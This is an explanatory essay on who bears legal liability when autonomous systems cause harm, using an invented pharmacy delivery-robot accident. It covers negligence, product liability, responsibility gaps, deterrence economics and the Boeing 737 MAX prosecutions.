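# Who answers for accidents caused by autonomous systems, and when penalties take the place of responsibility

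## How the law assigns blame for an accident, and where autonomous systems strain it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, trading programs and software agents that work through a task on their own. When such a system injures someone or loses someone's money, courts and regulators apply rules developed for people and simpler machines. Careless people pay for the damage they do, makers pay for defective products, and a few serious wrongs can lead to prison. An autonomous system can neither pay nor go to prison. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems count as objects, not persons, everywhere the law has settled the point. The victim therefore bears the loss unless the harm can be traced to a person or a company.

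In an invented example, a pharmacy in an English town delivers prescriptions by knee-high robot. The robot's navigation program keeps learning while in use, by trying small changes of speed and path and keeping those that shorten its trips. Over four months it has learned to drive fast and close to the shopfronts along one stretch of pavement at half past two, when that stretch is nearly always empty. One afternoon Joan Pell, a hairdresser, steps backwards out of the bakery there, and the robot hits her and breaks her hip. The programmer, who works for the manufacturer, had used a standard learning method and added a routine for avoiding pedestrians. The manufacturer's tester had run the robot for 9,000 hours among crowds, dogs and prams without an injury. The pharmacy, which owns the robot, had followed the manual and installed every update. The supervisor, a pharmacy employee who watches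 eight robots from a desk, was looking at the right screen but had less than a second to press stop. Pell's lost earnings, care and pain come to £100,000.

### What Joan Pell would have to prove

Pell's most obvious claim is in negligence, which means harming someone you had a duty to protect by failing to take reasonable care. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm that was foreseeable. She must prove each of these on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

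A duty of care is easy to establish near the end of the supply chain. The pharmacy runs a machine among pedestrians, so it almost certainly owes them care, and so does the manufacturer. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* in 1932, in which a woman said she had found a snail in her ginger beer, English courts have held manufacturers answerable to people who never dealt with them directly. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, finds it currently unclear what duties each firm further up the chain owes. One AI product may involve data suppliers, the developer of the underlying model, a firm that adapts the model to the task, and another that writes the surrounding software.

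The claim fails on breach because everyone did what a reasonable person in that job would do. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, a joint analysis by engineers, a doctor, a philosopher and a lawyer, add two points that would help the defence. Meeting official minimum standards is generally evidence of reasonable care, though such standards had hardly begun to appear for autonomous systems when they wrote. A maker may also knowingly take a risk if people want the product, it is as safe as reasonable spending can make it, and the danger is not far out of proportion to the benefit.

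Even if Pell finds a lapse, such as the tester skipping the trials around shop doorways, she must still show that her hip would not have been injured "but for" that lapse. This is difficult because the robot picked up its habit months after the tests ended, and its learned settings are numbers that don't by themselves reveal why it behaves as it does. The manufacturer could argue that the new behaviour was an intervening cause that broke the chain of causation. English courts relax the but-for test only where several parties each broke a duty and together produced a single harm; the victim may then need to show only that a party's breach contributed materially to it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored panel of lawyers, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the panel saw no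 reason in principle why this approach should not apply to AI. It would help a victim who has several careless defendants, but Pell has none.

Foreseeability is usually not a major obstacle to liability, even when a machine surprises its own makers. The Law Commission works through a case close to Pell's, in which a household robot injures an infant after an enormous number of clean tests and nobody can find out why. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable in law, and the exact mechanism need not be. It is foreseeable that a robot sharing a floor with a baby might hurt the baby, whatever the cause. But if everyone expects these systems to behave unexpectedly, perhaps every harm they cause is foreseeable, and then the test no longer distinguishes one case from another.

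Pell would be in a stronger position if the pharmacy had used a teenager on a bicycle instead of a robot. An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully it chose and trained that employee, so she would only have to prove that the cyclist rode carelessly and that the pharmacy employed him. A robot is not a person in law, so it cannot commit a tort (a civil wrong) for which the pharmacy would be liable. Burton and colleagues described this gap in 2019. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce's statement leaves it open, except where a party has a duty that it cannot delegate. A hospital has such a duty to treat its patients safely, so it would probably have to pay for harm that an AI system did to a patient, even if it had been careful in adopting the system. This exception does not help Pell, who was on a public pavement.

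The supervisor, however, is a person, so if she had been reading a magazine, the pharmacy would have to pay for her lapse. In the legal half of McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, the lawyer Phillip Morgan calls such a human operator a "short cut" to compensation. This helps victims, but it also gives Pell's lawyer a reason to scrutinize the supervisor most, even though she has the least power over what the robot does.

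Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, would make this search unnecessary. If it covered delivery robots as such, Pell would only have to prove that the robot hit her and broke her hip. English law has no such general rule for AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the taskforce's view that strict liability applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, and that otherwise, if no one is at fault, the victim bears the loss.

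Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm that a defective product causes. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, Pell need not show that anyone was careless, but she must show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The robot qualifies as a product, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that its navigation program alone probably would not. The European Union has rewritten its product liability directive to cover standalone software and, according to the law firm Freshfields, to ease the burden of proof in some cases.

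American courts mostly sort defects into three kinds, and the sorting is useful because each kind would send Pell looking for different evidence:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly soldered bumper sensor. Pell would need an engineer to open up this particular robot, and the factory's care would be no defence. But her robot matched its drawings.
- A design defect affects every unit. In most states she would have to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This is her best argument: the manufacturer could have set a speed limit near doorways that no amount of learning could override, at a cost of a few seconds a trip.
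- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction. She would say that the manual should have told the pharmacy that the robot's habits drift and that somebody should review its routes every month, and she would have to persuade the court that the pharmacy would then have done so.

Only the rule on manufacturing defects is really strict. Claims about design and warnings depend on what a reasonable maker would have done, which is in effect a negligence test.

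British manufacturers have two further defences. They are not liable if the defect did not exist when they supplied the robot, or if scientific knowledge at the time would not have let a producer discover it. Burton and colleagues think the two defences together make claims over learned behaviour hard to sustain, unless the way the machine learns is itself the defect. A good deal may therefore depend on whether Pell's lawyer describes the defect as the robot's habit of keeping close to the shopfronts, which it learned after the sale, or as its freedom to learn to move into doorways, which it had when it left the factory.

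If that argument works, and the court also finds that the pharmacy ignored two complaints from shopkeepers and that Pell should have looked behind her, it might assign 60 per cent of the fault to the manufacturer, 30 to the pharmacy and 10 to Pell. Her £100,000 would then fall to £90,000. (The taskforce's example of a victim's share, in Mishcon de Reya's account, is a traveller who follows a route planned by an AI system, knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists.) In England Pell can collect the whole £90,000 from either defendant, who may then recover the other's share. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, point out that a business that pays for an AI failure can use the same 1978 statute to seek a contribution from the developer. Many American states instead hold each defendant to its own percentage. If the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, Pell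 gets £90,000 from the pharmacy under the English rule and £30,000 under the rule in those states. Both rules only divide liability that a court has already found, and in the accident as first told, with careful people and no proven defect, there is none.

### Who pays whom, and who admits what

Compensation is only one of the ways such a case can end, and newspapers tend to run the others together.

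| Outcome | Who pays whom | What the payer admits |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The defendant, or its insurer, pays the victim to make good the loss | Usually nothing; the court finds liability over a denial |
| Punitive damages | The defendant pays the victim a further sum, as punishment and deterrent | Usually nothing; the court finds conduct much worse than carelessness |
| Settlement without admission | The defendant pays the victim, or a regulator, under an agreement | Nothing, and no court decides who was right |
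| Regulatory penalty | The company pays the state for breaking a rule | It varies; some companies pay while neither admitting nor denying the breach |
| Criminal conviction | The offender pays a fine to the state or goes to prison; a court may also order compensation | Guilt, if the offender pleads guilty; otherwise the prosecution proves it beyond reasonable doubt |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | The company pays the state, and sometimes victims too | Usually a written statement of facts, without a conviction |

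Most victims who get money get it through a settlement. Morgan, McDermid and Porter explain that a company has little to gain from defending a case that it will probably lose in public. The terms usually stay private. If Pell settled, she would have her money, but the next person such a robot knocks down would have no judgment to rely on.

A regulatory penalty does not depend on Pell at all. If a rule obliged the manufacturer to report collisions and it kept quiet about hers, it would owe the state a fine, and would owe the same fine had she walked away unhurt. None of it would go to her. (Whether it would change the manufacturer's conduct depends on what the company stood to gain and how likely it was to be caught.)

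Criminal courts require a much higher degree of fault than civil ones, so many people who carelessly cause a death are never charged. A guilty mind is even harder to prove in a company, because prosecutors must usually attribute to it the knowledge of some human being. The Law Commission imagines a firm whose AI system handles all its letters to investors and learns that false statements bring in more money. No employee reads the letters, so the company probably did not know that they were false. It was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which may be hard to prove about a well-tested system. The investors have lost money to what would be fraud if a salesman had done it, but perhaps nobody has committed an offence.

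In a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files a charge and suspends it, typically for two or three years. The company pays, reforms whatever went wrong and may have to accept an outside monitor. The prosecutor drops the charge if the company keeps to the terms, and otherwise can revive the case and use the company's own statement of facts. In England, a judge must approve the agreement, and it is available only for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery, so it could not settle a case about physical injury. American prosecutors face fewer restrictions.

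### Matthias's responsibility gap

The discussion so far assumes that if Pell fails, it will be because of the evidence or the wording of a statute. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn raise a deeper problem, because there may be nobody it would be fair to blame.

He starts from a common view among philosophers, that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between courses of action. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It lists what the machine will do, and whoever switches the machine on accepts that list. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, which is how people expect it to behave. If you burn your house down while using a candle in the normal way, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible,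 because people don't expect candles to explode.

The programmer of a machine that learns in service writes a method for acquiring behaviour, so the behaviour itself is not fixed in advance. Matthias traces the loss of control through successive techniques. In older rule-based programs, an engineer could read each rule and correct it. A neural network stores its knowledge in numerical weights, where nobody can read it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while at work, so mistakes are part of the method. One of his examples is a bank of lifts in a ninety-floor tower that keeps adapting to the traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but it cannot say what the lifts will do on a given day. A human supervisor cannot always make up for this loss of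 control, because some machines act too fast and others are used precisely where no expert is available.

He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap. Another of his examples is nearly the same as Pell's accident. In it, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child.

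The argument is persuasive about blame but weaker about compensation. Matthias sets aside statistical knowledge in a footnote because knowing how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against an error. But negligence has never required anyone to predict the particular accident. A manufacturer that knows roughly how often its robots will hit somebody knows enough for a court to ask whether it took reasonable care. Matthias could pass over this because he deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, separating them only where he has to.

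Responsibility gaps need to be distinguished from liability gaps. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame, namely control and knowledge. A liability gap is a harm for which existing law requires no one to compensate the victim. Pell's accident falls into both if she cannot prove a defect. If Parliament had made owners of delivery robots strictly liable, she would have her £100,000, but there would still be nobody to blame. A liability gap can also exist without a responsibility gap. A developer who carelessly releases a free bookkeeping program may plainly be at fault for the losses of strangers who relied on it, yet English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

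Burton and colleagues measure the liability gap by comparing the machine with the human worker it replaces, which shows why the gap matters beyond a single victim. If the pharmacy is liable for a careless cyclist but not for a robot that does the same thing, it saves money by switching to the robot even if the robot is somewhat more dangerous, and the people the robot hits bear the cost of their injuries. The Law Commission is less concerned, because many harms that people do to one another already go uncompensated, and it thinks a gap needs filling only where it defeats the purpose of liability. These views are compatible. Pell may have no right to payment for every misfortune, but it is hard to see why her chances of compensation should depend on whether a cyclist or a robot was carrying the pills.

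### Three replies

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues from history that general rules about harm, fraud and contract cope well with new machines. From the printing press to the lift, he says, such machines have brought wonder, then alarm, then hasty legislation. He objects that early statutes freeze a technology before lawmakers can understand it, and that large companies help to write them. Negligence law also supports his case, because it does not depend on anyone understanding the machine. In 1863, a man hit by a barrel of flour falling from a dealer's window could not say how it came to fall, and an English court treated the accident itself as evidence of carelessness. The taskforce reached a similar view of AI in 2026.

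The barrel, however, was under one dealer's control. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) objects that the assumption of a single controller hardly fits a system whose behaviour manufacturers, programmers and users all shape. The taskforce itself conceded that liability gaps may arise over proof of causation, the Law Gazette reported. Judges can adapt old rules only when a case reaches judgment, which a settlement prevents.

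A related reply accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is objectionable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and nobody then insists that someone must be to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would tolerate blameless accidents with AI as long as the risk is as low as is technically feasible and no group bears an unfair share of it. That seems right as far as it goes, but engineers have had a long time to learn what reasonable care requires for a bridge. For a robot that changes its own behavior, the standard of care is still in dispute, and if the industry's experts set it, they will tend to find that the industry met it.

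Insurance is a more practical remedy for Pell, who needs money for her hip rather than a verdict. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways societies spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. An insurer that must pay for every robot injury will also charge more for dangerous robots, which gives owners a reason to buy safer ones. But ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so in a liability gap the pharmacy's policy would pay Pell nothing. Legislators would first have to make insurers directly liable, as Parliament did in 2018 for crashes of self-driving cars. Even then, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue, knowing who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. Pell may want an explanation. An engineer who knows that the policy will cover the damage has less reason to look for the fault, and a rich company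 can simply treat the premium as a business expense.

The strongest objection to Matthias is that people made relevant choices before the accident. Nobody chose for the robot to hit Pell, but somebody chose to sell a machine that keeps learning among pedestrians, and somebody chose to have one supervisor watch eight of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who sends a car onto public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. That manager "could and should have known better", because the unpredictability was itself known. Some philosophers go further and say that AI accidents have too many responsible people, not too few. However, the objection is strongest when the earlier decisions were reckless. In Pell's case the choice to deploy was also reasonable, after 9,000 clean hours, and blaming a person for a reasonable choice because it turned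 out badly is the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid. When many people each contributed a little, there is also a risk that blame will fall on whoever was most immediately involved, in this case the supervisor at the screen. McDermid and Porter report experts' estimates that a person can concentrate on pure monitoring for 10 to 30 minutes at most, and they doubt that anyone can have a duty to do what people predictably cannot.

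### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, grades vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the car only warns or brakes in an emergency, at Level 1 software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. Level 2 is still driver assistance, and a human must keep watching the road. SAE's (2021) chart of the levels states that the human is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. A Level 3 car may drive itself through a traffic jam but can call on the human to take over, a Level 4 car such as a local driverless taxi never needs to, and Level 5 would work everywhere. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator,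 also draws its main line between Level 2 and Level 3. The line matters in court because a lawyer can argue that the human driver in a Level 2 crash was negligent, but a driverless taxi has no human driver. Holding the human responsible at Level 2 also assumes that people can supervise a car that mostly drives itself. McDermid and Porter describe a test of this in which Volvo told drivers that their autonomous car would not respond to emergencies and that they must brake themselves. A third of them braked promptly, a third waited to see what the car would do and braked late, and a third never braked.

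## When a fine deters and when it becomes a cost of doing business

If a court makes the manufacturer of the delivery robot pay for Joan Pell's broken hip, other manufacturers learn what such an injury costs and have a reason to spend money on preventing the next one. The strength of that reason depends on how much a firm has to pay and how often. Economists have a simple model that helps explain why companies change what they do in response to some fines but treat others as a routine expense.

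### The deterrence model

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs what he stands to gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, applied similar reasoning to the extra sums that American courts award on top of compensation. On this view, a firm takes a precaution when it costs less than the payments the firm can expect to avoid by taking it. Let *c* be the cost of the precaution, *r* the amount by which it reduces the chance of an accident, *p* the chance that the firm has to pay if an accident happens, and *D* the sum it then pays. The firm takes the precaution if

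*c* < *r* × *p* × *D*

For society as a whole, the precaution is worth taking if *c* < *r* × *H*, where *H* is the harm the accident does. The two conditions are the same when *D* = *H* / *p*. A firm that pays for only half of its accidents should therefore pay twice the harm each time, and a firm that pays for all of them should pay exactly the harm.

Suppose a robotaxi company can spend $2 million on better sensors, which would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $5 million to $1 million, a saving of twice what the sensors cost. But suppose the company pays for only one accident in three. Everything that made Pell's claim hard to prove lowers *p*, the chance that the company pays. The sensors would then save the company only about $1.3 million, less than their $2 million cost, so it would do better financially without them.

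| What the company pays after an accident | What the sensors save it | Does it buy them for $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, every time | $4 million | Yes |
| $50 million, one time in three | $1.33 million | No |
| $75 million, one time in three | $2 million | Indifferent |
| $150 million, one time in three | $4 million | Yes |
| $1.5 million, every time | $0.12 million | No |

At $75 million the company breaks even on these sensors, but it would still turn down a $3 million system that prevented the same $4 million of harm. It values safety as highly as everyone else does only when the total reaches $150 million, made up of $50 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. A higher total also does harm, because at $300 million the company would spend up to $8 million to prevent $4 million of harm, or would give up on robotaxis.

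As the bottom row shows, a fine as small as $1.5 million gives a company almost no reason to buy the sensors, even if the regulator never misses an accident. The American road-safety regulator fined the robotaxi firm Cruise that amount in 2024 over incomplete crash reports. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, note that European legislators generally pair strict liability with limits on the kind or amount of damages. Strict liability raises *p*, but the limits lower *D*, so the two changes can cancel out.

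A firm's ability to pay limits how much a fine can deter it. A start-up worth $60 million cannot pay $150 million, so the sensors save it at most $1.6 million and it leaves them out. The law professor John Coffee called this the deterrence trap in 1981. It affects precisely the firms that take the largest risks relative to their size.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead look for malice or recklessness, and the size of the award often depends on how angry the jury is. Calandrillo (2012) criticizes this approach, arguing that a defendant that has escaped liability before, even by luck, should pay extra even if its conduct was unremarkable, and that morally offensive conduct does not by itself justify an enormous award.

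Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect juries to award punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, against makers of self-driving cars than in earlier lawsuits over cars. They list evidence that a manufacturer did a cost-benefit analysis among the things that turn jurors against it, yet Polinsky and Shavell want every firm to do one. Marchant and Bazzi also describe a San Francisco motorcyclist who ran into a self-driving General Motors car in 2017. Police blamed him alone in their report, but he sued and GM settled. If makers routinely pay for accidents they didn't cause, they face the opposite problem from the one in the table, and they may hold back cars that would have saved lives.

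### Prices and sanctions

The discussion so far has treated a fine as an amount that a firm enters in its accounts. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which is a payment for doing what the law allows, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing what the law forbids. The coins in a parking meter are a price, while a ticket for parking across a fire station's doors is a sanction.

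A price rises gradually with the harm, so drivers park a little less when the meter charges more. A sanction begins abruptly where conduct becomes forbidden, and if it is large enough, nearly everyone complies. If officials set a price 20 per cent too low, people will take too little care, but a stiff sanction set 20 per cent too low may deter just as well. Cooter therefore recommends prices where officials can measure the harm but don't know how much care is right, and sanctions where they know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm.

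Suppose the law required the $2 million sensors and inspectors caught one offender in four. Any fine above $8 million would be enough to deter the company from skipping them, and $9 million would work as well as $30 million. A $5 million fine would not deter it, because skipping the sensors would save $2 million and cost an average of $1.25 million in fines. The rule would still look like a prohibition, but the company would treat the fine as a fee. This is what people usually mean when they say a fine has become a cost of doing business.

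(Negligence law has a jump in it too, because a careful firm owes nothing even when an accident happens. If the robotaxi company would escape all liability by fitting the sensors, they save it 10 per cent of a third of $50 million, which is $1.67 million. That's better than $1.33 million and still too little.)

The best-known evidence that a fine can turn into a price comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted the late parents. Then, for twelve weeks, six of the centres charged a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres had no fine.

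Lateness roughly doubled in the six day-care centres that introduced a fine and stayed level in the four that did not. When the six centres dropped the fine, parents kept arriving late.

The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on what parents knew. The contract between parents and centre had never specified what would happen if they came late, so a cautious parent might have feared something unpleasant, such as losing the place. In this account, parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was removed.

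*Is a Fine Still a Price?* reports more than 2,000 citations of the day-care study, which covered only ten centres. The study does not show that fines in general backfire. Its fine was under one per cent of a monthly bill of about 1,400 shekels, and it did not test a much larger one, such as 500 shekels. It is also doubtful that parents' guilt about a tired teacher has much of an equivalent in a corporate legal department. The explanation about information applies much better to companies. Firms imagine the worst when a regulator has never punished a certain kind of failure, and they learn from its first settlement how severe the penalty really is.

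### Whether a price is enough

When critics complain that a fine has become a cost of doing business, an economist may reply that the fine is working as it should, provided it is the right size. If a safety system costs $6 million and prevents $4 million of harm, a company that skips it and pays for the accidents has made the right decision, because the $2 million difference can do more good elsewhere. Every society tolerates some accidents on these terms, for example by allowing road traffic. Banning the conduct, or punishing it so heavily that no firm would risk it, would stop useful activity along with harmful activity.

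This defence depends on getting the sum right, and *D* = *H* / *p* is hard to apply. A court has to guess *p* because nobody keeps a record of the accidents for which a company escaped payment. *H* is also hard to estimate when people die. A perfectly compensated victim would be indifferent between having the accident with the money and having no accident, and no parent is indifferent in that way about losing a child. Lawyers and economists do put figures on deaths, and they have to when setting speed limits. But those figures measure what people will spend to reduce a risk, and the survivors have not agreed to accept that sum for a death.

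The philosopher John Danaher adds an objection that would apply even if the penalty were calculated perfectly. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he argues that people who suffer a serious wrong want to punish someone who deserves it, and that paying the victim doesn't satisfy that desire. When an accident falls into Matthias's responsibility gap, nobody deserves punishment but the desire to punish remains. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap. He thinks it will probably lead to scapegoating and a loss of trust in the law, though he allows that it might also be an opportunity for people who want to get rid of retribution altogether.

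Danaher's point is much stronger against payments in place of a trial than against payments as such. A judge who convicts a company, explains what it did and then fines it has expressed blame about as clearly as an institution can, but a company that pays the same amount in a settlement without admitting anything avoids that blame. It's also not obvious that the desire to punish deserves to be satisfied when an accident was nobody's fault. When somebody did wrong, as in the case that follows, the families' demand is much more reasonable.

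### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted its 737 MAX airliner with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It was autonomous only in a simple sense, since it learned nothing and did what its designers had specified. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, readings from a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly. Both planes crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the appeal court's ruling in the criminal case, attributes the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. Accident investigators also criticised the design for relying on a single sensor.

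Prosecutors did not charge Boeing with killing anyone. They charged it in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had deceived the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training a new model requires. On the same day they filed the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the company, which suspended the charge for three years. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to a total of $2,513.6 million, made up as follows:

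- $243.6 million, just under 10 per cent, was a criminal penalty for the Treasury.
- $1,770 million, about 70 per cent, was compensation to airlines that could not fly their grounded planes, less whatever Boeing had already paid them.
- $500 million, about 20 per cent, went to the families of the dead, or some $1.4 million for each victim.

The Fox Business headline *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge* described the whole sum as a fine. Fox Business reported that Boeing took a charge of $743.6 million for the settlement, which is exactly the penalty plus the families' money. The airlines' share, by far the largest, evidently added nothing to that charge.

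The penalty is the part meant to punish, and prosecutors calculated it in a way Polinsky and Shavell would not recommend. They started with Boeing's gain of $243.6 million, which was the company's own estimate of the cost of full-flight simulator training for the new model. The federal sentencing guidelines gave a range of one to two times the gain, and prosecutors chose the bottom. The multiplier reflects how culpable the company was and whether it cooperated, but not how likely it was to get away with it. A company that loses only its gain if caught, and keeps it otherwise, has nothing to lose by trying. Even at twice the gain, the penalty alone deters only a company that thinks it is more likely than not to be caught.

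In a separate paper, Polinsky and Shavell ask whether liability should be based on the injurer's gain or the victim's harm. In their example, skipping a $1,000 precaution causes $10,000 of harm. If the court bases liability on the gain and slightly underestimates it, skipping the precaution becomes profitable. If the court bases liability on the harm and makes a similar error, the injurer still loses far more than it saved. In 2024, lawyers for some of the Boeing crash victims' families likewise focused on harm, asking prosecutors to seek a fine of about $24.8 billion based on the losses from the crashes. American law permits a fine of twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss, but a fine based on loss requires the prosecution to show that the crime caused it. Prosecutors would have had to trace two crashes to a deception about training, and a jury might have been harder to convince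 of that link than the families were.

#### The man who stood trial

Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only person to face a criminal trial. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021, and a jury acquitted him of all charges on 23 March 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. At the time of the verdict, he faced four counts of wire fraud for allegedly deceiving the FAA and two airlines. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* quotes Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, who thought Forkner "certainly not innocent" but agreed with the verdict and called him a scapegoat. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* blames prosecutors for picking a mid-level employee while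 senior officers and directors escaped prosecution.

An acquittal means only that the jury had a reasonable doubt, so it did not contradict Boeing's confession. In the 2021 agreement, prosecutors attributed the deception to two technical pilots and found that senior management had not facilitated it, which was one of their reasons for not imposing an outside monitor. A jury then acquitted the only pilot they tried. The company had therefore admitted a crime for which no person was answerable, which looks a lot like Danaher's gap. But this gap arose from the way a large firm divides its work and from the prosecutors' choice of whom to charge, not because MCAS was too complicated for anyone to control.

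#### From breach to dismissal

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Department of Justice was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a programme to prevent and detect fraud. The department could then have gone to trial with Boeing's signed confession, but it negotiated a guilty plea instead. Under its *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing would have received a conviction, three years' probation and an independent monitor chosen by the government. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024 because diversity policy would play a part in choosing the monitor and the court would have only a small role.

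The next deal was gentler. Under the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed that May, prosecutors undertook to drop the charge.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $487.2 million, less the $243.6 million already paid | $487.2 million, less the same credit |
| Victims' families | $500 million | Whatever the judge ordered | A further $444.5 million |
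| Boeing's own spending on compliance and safety | No fixed sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million, counted from July 2024 |
| Outside supervision | Reports to prosecutors | Monitor chosen by the government | Consultant engaged by Boeing |
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |

News reports put the 2025 deal at $1.1 billion, and the appeal court's opinion refers to "$1.1 billion in fines". But only $243.6 million was a new penalty, and about $455 million was money that Boeing would spend on itself. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) observed that a non-prosecution agreement is the best result a corporate target can get short of prosecutors declining the case, especially for a company already facing a charge.

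O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. The Texas Lawbook quotes him calling the government's worry about losing at trial "unserious", given that Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the offence. He agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. FlightGlobal reported that he still granted the government's request. He had found no bad faith on the government's part and more than bare assertions behind its reasons, and he read the law as barring him from refusing merely because he thought the deal was poor. Boeing promised to honour the agreement and continue its safety work, according to Fortune (2025).

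In 2023, O'Connor ruled that prosecutors had violated the objecting families' rights by making the 2021 deal without consulting them, but he gave them no remedy, and the Fifth Circuit called their petition premature. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the same complaint was now moot, because Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement. It also held that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complains that they lost first for coming too early and then for coming too late. The court's technical answer is that they should have challenged the 2025 deal directly. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court refused a rehearing on 22 May and issued its final mandate on 18 June. Not every family wanted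 a trial, and the Fifth Circuit records that opinions were mixed when prosecutors described the 2025 deal to them.

The civil courts did compensate victims' families. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, and in return the families in that litigation gave up their claims for punitive damages. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million for one death in August 2026. By comparison, the two criminal agreements together come to about $2.7 million per victim.

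Excluding what Boeing agreed to spend on itself, its commitments under the two agreements come to about $3.2 billion, thirteen times what it saved on simulators. Risking that sum for the savings made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay was below 8 per cent. The grounding cost far more, $18.6 billion by Boeing's estimate in January 2020. In theory, the total was large enough to deter any company that foresaw it. Either nobody at Boeing expected a crash, or the people who made the decisions did not expect to pay for one.

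### Who ends up paying

A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money. Many bought their shares after the offence, and few could have stopped it, while the managers who took the risk may have left. Some of the cost can fall on employees and customers. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both 737 Max crashes, left with pay and benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid the securities regulator a $1 million penalty over misleading public statements, without admitting or denying the findings, and Boeing paid $200 million. Shareholders can sue the directors for failing to supervise, but such suits are hard to win. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that in August 2026 a Delaware court dismissed one over the Alaska Airlines blowout.

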